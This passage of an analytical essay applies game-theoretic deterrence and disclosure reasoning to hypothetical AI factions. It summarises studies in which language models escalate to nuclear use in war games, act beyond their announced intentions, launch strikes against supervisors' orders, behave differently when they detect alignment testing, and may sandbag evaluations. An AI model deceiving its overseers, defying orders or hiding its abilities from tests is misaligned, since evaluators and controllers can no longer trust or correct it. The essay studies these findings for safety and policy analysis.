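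### What R infers from silence

If A says nothing about disarming capabilities, R will draw conclusions from that silence. The standard result in disclosure theory, *unraveling*, is that R can learn almost as much from silence as from a statement.

Suppose a faction may have 0, 1, 2 or 3 disarming weapons, all equally likely, and can prove the true number at no cost. If every faction stayed silent, R would assume an average of 1.5. A faction with none would therefore prove that it has none. The remaining silent factions would then average 2, so a faction with one weapon would prove its number too. That would raise the average to 2.5, and a faction with two would do the same. R can then conclude that any faction that stays silent has three.

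This directly threatens the rule, because a faction that gives detailed proof of its retaliatory forces and says nothing about its other forces invites R to assume the worst.

But the argument assumes that an innocent faction could prove its innocence. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that unraveling can fail if disclosure is costly, if other players don't know whether a player can disclose, or if disclosure exposes a weak point. In the example, suppose only half of all factions can prove their numbers. Those with no weapons or one weapon still disclose if they can, but a faction with two now does better to stay silent, because R's estimate for a silent faction is only about 1.8. If 90 per cent of factions could prove their numbers, the estimate would be about 2.5.

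The difficulty of proving absence therefore gives A some cover. Better verification would remove that cover, and could hurt A even if A chose not to use it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that being able to disclose evidence may leave a party worse off than having no way to disclose any. A would also draw more suspicion if it were open about everything else, because R could see that A was able to provide proof when it wanted to.

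R has reason to be careful even with what A proves. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which a cautious player judges each move by its worst possible result. Its opponent truthfully commits to how it will respond to one of the moves, which rules out that move's worst result, and the cautious player switches to it. The opponent raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 by choosing which truth to disclose.

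### How much inspection A can afford

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no arrangement does both. DiGiovanni and Clifton's example is a simple case, because the inspectors can't assess the army without finding its weak point.

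Suppose R won't believe that A has kept an agreement unless it can inspect 90 per cent of A's facilities, but could destroy A's means of retaliation after seeing 60 per cent of them. No level of inspection would then satisfy R and leave A safe. If A spread its forces out so that R would need to see 95 per cent before it could disarm A, R could inspect between 90 and 95 per cent without threatening A's ability to retaliate. Survivable forces thus make inspection safer and an attack less attractive, and A might do well to build them before offering to prove anything else.

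R can search its own command network for A's footholds without learning any of A's secrets except the footholds it finds. A could help by handing over the tools it uses to detect intrusions in its own systems. If R found nothing, it would have only negative evidence, but it would have been free to choose where to look.

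## Would AI rivals respond as the argument assumes?

However well a faction proves that it can retaliate, the proof prevents an attack only if retaliation can deter the rival. Such a rival has to meet five conditions:

- It has something to lose that retaliation can reach.
- It believes that the victim would carry out the retaliation.
- It expects the victim to work out who attacked.
- It acts as one agent.
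- It has time to weigh a signal before it must act.

Cold War governments more or less fit the argument's assumptions about rivals. An AI faction might not, because it can copy itself, may have unusual goals and can act very fast.

### What retaliation can reach

An AI faction can spread copies of itself widely, whereas a government can't move its whole population out of range of enemy missiles. How much this protects the faction depends on what it wants. Suppose R has 50 copies, and A's retaliation would destroy each of them with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. If R cares about how much its copies can do together, it expects to lose 90 per cent of that capacity. If R cares only that at least one copy survives, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of success, so A's threat would do little to deter it.

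R may also want only to complete one task. If A's retaliation would arrive after that, R would lose nothing it cares about. Other unusual goals could make deterrence easier. A faction that wanted to gather resources for as long as possible would have a very long future to lose, and might be more cautious than a human leader.

### Who attacked, and who decided to

In an earlier example, R gained 50 by attacking and lost 100 if A retaliated, so R held back only if it thought retaliation was more than 50 per cent likely. If A would certainly punish an attacker it had identified, but had only a 40 per cent chance of identifying R, R would attack. Copies make identification harder. If R and T run the same software, or a thief has a copy of R, the style of an attack points to several suspects. A may also have never heard of some suspects, since in Dam's model no agent knows that its list of the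 others is complete. A very fast attack could force A to retaliate before it had finished investigating, and A might then punish the wrong faction.

A threat against a faction also has to influence whoever controls its weapons. Suppose R consists of 100 copies that can each launch an attack, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 63 per cent.

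Copies of the same model may not agree, since current models often give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, and put every version of each question to each model five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack in some runs but not in others.

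A faction's decision procedure could correct this or make it worse. If five copies each independently have a 20 per cent chance of favouring an attack, the chance of an attack is about 67 per cent when any one of them can launch it and about 6 per cent when a majority must agree.

### Time to weigh a signal

Speed is a problem only when attacks speed up more than checking does. If R thinks ten times faster and an attack takes a tenth of the time, R has as much opportunity to consider a signal as before. But inspecting a data centre could still take days, while an intruder already inside a network might need only seconds to cause damage. R would then have to rely on what it knew before the crisis began, so A should prove that its forces are survivable well before it needs them to deter anyone.

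### Why retaliate after losing?

Retaliation can't undo an attack and, as Schelling noted, may provoke a second one, so the victim may prefer to do nothing. If R foresees this, it may attack even though A's forces would survive and could do terrible damage.

Human governments partly escape this problem because people want revenge, or because an attacker can't rule that out. An AI faction might benefit less from this doubt, especially if R runs the same model and can ask a copy what it would do.

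The usual answer is for A to bind itself in advance. Schelling illustrated a mild form of this with two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might fall by accident. In a stronger form, A hands the decision to a machine that will retaliate even if A no longer wants to.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones, whether or not Russia had automated them. All three surveys gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.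 The public, unlike the politicians, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

These were threats by an invader, not promises to retaliate, and humans judged them. Still, their judgments suggest that a faction that automated its retaliation might lead its rival to take the threat seriously and also arm against it.

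An AI faction might commit to retaliation more firmly than a government can. It could change its own goals so it would want to retaliate, or give control of its reserve to a simple program that it could not recall. R would have to check this, but nobody yet knows how to prove that the code a faction shows is the code it runs.

The same arrangement could carry out the threat by mistake. Suppose R has a 3 per cent chance of attacking A in any year. If A automates its retaliation, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent, but the system has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a war over a false alarm. The total risk falls to about 1.5 per cent, so A is safer. If R then builds a similar system, the total rises to about 2.5 per cent. If T builds one too, it reaches about 3.5 per cent, which is higher than the original 3 per cent.

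A can reduce the danger by making the automatic response small or having the system wait for confirmation. Waiting is safe only if A's forces can survive in the meantime, which is another reason to make them survivable. But if A can change its mind during the delay, R has less reason to believe the threat.

### Could capable AIs simply avoid war?

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider when researchers could usefully try to prevent conflict between AGIs. Researchers would have little to do if such systems could always avoid war by themselves. They might be able to, because war is wasteful and capable AIs might be better than governments at finding a settlement, proving what they know and keeping their promises.

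*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a Center on Long-Term Risk series, supports a conditional version of this hope. If private information isn't a problem, and the parties can make binding commitments and don't have entirely opposed preferences, there are equilibria in which they avoid fighting. Conditional disclosure, of the kind DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed, could help with private information. The other two conditions may be harder to meet.

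Commitment matters even when the parties have found a fair solution. In one of the centre's examples, two countries both claim a holy site that they can't divide, and might agree to award it by lottery. Suppose the site is worth 100 to each country, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each and give each an even chance of winning. War is worth 30 to each country, and the lottery is worth 50. But once a country has lost the lottery, it gets nothing by conceding and can still expect 30 from a war. The lottery therefore works only if both countries can bind themselves to accept the result.

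Even parties that can bind themselves may fail to coordinate. If A and R each irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 60 per cent of a disputed resource before hearing of the other's commitment, they have to fight. More intelligence doesn't settle which of them should give way, and faster action leaves less time to notice that the other has already committed. The ability to make binding commitments, which would make a peace agreement reliable and a threat of retaliation believable, also makes this mistake possible.

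Opposed preferences are a different kind of problem. Suppose R counts each unit A loses as a unit gained. A war in which each side loses 20 units then leaves R no worse off on balance, so R has no reason to look for a settlement. Retaliation could still deter R, but it would have to hurt R more than it hurt A.

### Language models in simulated crises

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from experiments in which language models run imaginary states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two worrying early results. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A faction of agents that disobey orders like this would fail the condition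 that it acts as one. More recent experiments have used more capable models and, in some cases, had them actually interact with each other.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 18 against one another and three against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced their intentions and then acted simultaneously. Their actions could differ from their announcements. The game occasionally made a nuclear action more extreme than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident.

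Claude acted roughly as it had announced on 72 per cent of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75 per cent and Gemini on 50 per cent. On some of the other turns, a player did less than it had threatened. Claude's pattern looks more like deliberate deception. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further than it had announced.

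At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures count any use, not only first use. Gemini once chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Automated retaliation carries the same danger. No player ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing.

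Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of the players' 285 explicit conditional threats. Having stronger forces did not help much either. GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority in the games without a deadline but lost all of those it played against other models, because they had learned to expect restraint from it.

These results are only weak evidence against deterrence, because the game was a poor test of the rule. Players gained territory by escalating further than their opponents, so restraint put a player at a disadvantage. By default, an all-out nuclear exchange destroyed only about 18 per cent of a side's nuclear forces in a turn, so a disarming strike was hardly possible. Each player also saw an estimate of both sides' forces on every turn, so players could not choose which capabilities to reveal, although they could hide their intentions and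 accidents.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne argues that the certainty of defeat overcame the restraint the model had learned in training. The fact that nobody can answer an attack made on the last turn may also have contributed, although half of the deadline games ended well before then.

In one scenario, which resembled Schelling's surprise-attack game, the players were told that the enemy was preparing to strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. But Claude, playing against Gemini, treated the intelligence as doubtful and began by returning its forces to their original positions.

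Copies of the same model didn't reliably keep the peace with each other. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game, in which the players chose each round between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game at once. Two versions of GPT-5, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model played 320 games, 80 in each of four versions:

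- In the basic game, 65 per cent ended in war, nearly always in the first round.
- When the players could exchange public messages, 42.5 per cent did.
- With three players instead of two, 81.3 per cent did.
- When the players knew that there would be ten rounds, every game did.

The messages were not binding, so it is encouraging that they had an effect. But the rules ranked attacking a peaceful opponent above peace, unlike those of Schelling's game, and the victim had no chance to retaliate.

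Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested what models recommend when the prompt rules out retaliation. Nine models advised a nuclear power whose rival had no nuclear weapons, in what the prompt presented as a board game. In one scenario their side was already winning, so a nuclear attack was unnecessary. When asked in English, four of the models, including GPT-5.2, still recommended an attack every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 40 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but Opus recommended an attack 90 per cent of the time when its side was losing. Asking in Japanese cut Sonnet's rate in the winning scenario to zero.

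So fear of retaliation is not the only thing that restrains some models, and the other restraints can depend on who is winning or on the language of the question. The rival in Touchent's experiment never had nuclear weapons, so the results can't show whether retaliation would have deterred the models that always attacked.

| Study | Models | Size | What players could signal or hide | How often they used force |
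|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | They could lie about intentions and hide accidents | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Chupilkin | 4 | 320 games | They could send public messages in one version | War in 42.5% to 100% of games, depending on the version |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs of each model in each scenario and language | Nothing | From never to always, depending on the model, scenario and language |
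| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Nothing beyond the recommended action | Nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers, nuclear threats in 8% to 22% |

The low rate of nuclear use in the last row doesn't contradict Payne's result, because Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, while Payne's players had many turns to escalate against a live opponent.

None of these experiments varied the disclosure of retaliatory and disarming capabilities separately, so they can't show whether a model would hold back after learning that its rival's forces could survive an attack, or attack after learning that its rival could disarm it.

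### When a model recognises a test

Testing A, or a copy of the same model, could mislead R about how A would behave. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), twenty models rated how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100, given forecasts of its success, popularity, casualties and cost. Adding a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values made all 20 models less willing and lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3.

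The sentence also changed which factor affected the models most. It was the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 of the 20 with it. R could conclude from such a test that A cared mostly about civilians, when A's decision would really depend on whether an attack was likely to work.

That result gives the rule some indirect support, because survivable forces deter by making an attack less likely to work. But the prompts described the probability of success only as "low" or "high", and no rival had tried to convince the models of it.

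Models can also recognise a test without being told. Nolan's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so, and told its testers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because of the company's findings about the model's awareness of tests.

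A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform worse than it can. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The admission is about the limits of the tests and isn't evidence that the model was sandbagging, although one OpenAI researcher said he was very worried that it was doing so on safety tasks it disliked.

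Refusals cause a milder version of the problem, because a model that declines a dangerous task may be able to do it. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's solution of counting such refusals as successes and treating the score as an upper limit on the model's ability. R could be just as cautious and treat every failure by A as possible concealment, but then no test could reassure it.

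Suppose R thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A can break into R's command network. R sets A a similar problem, which A would solve nine times in ten if it had the ability and tried, and A fails. If R is sure that A tried, its estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. If R thinks a capable A would fail on purpose half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19 per cent. If R thinks a capable A would always fail on purpose, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent.
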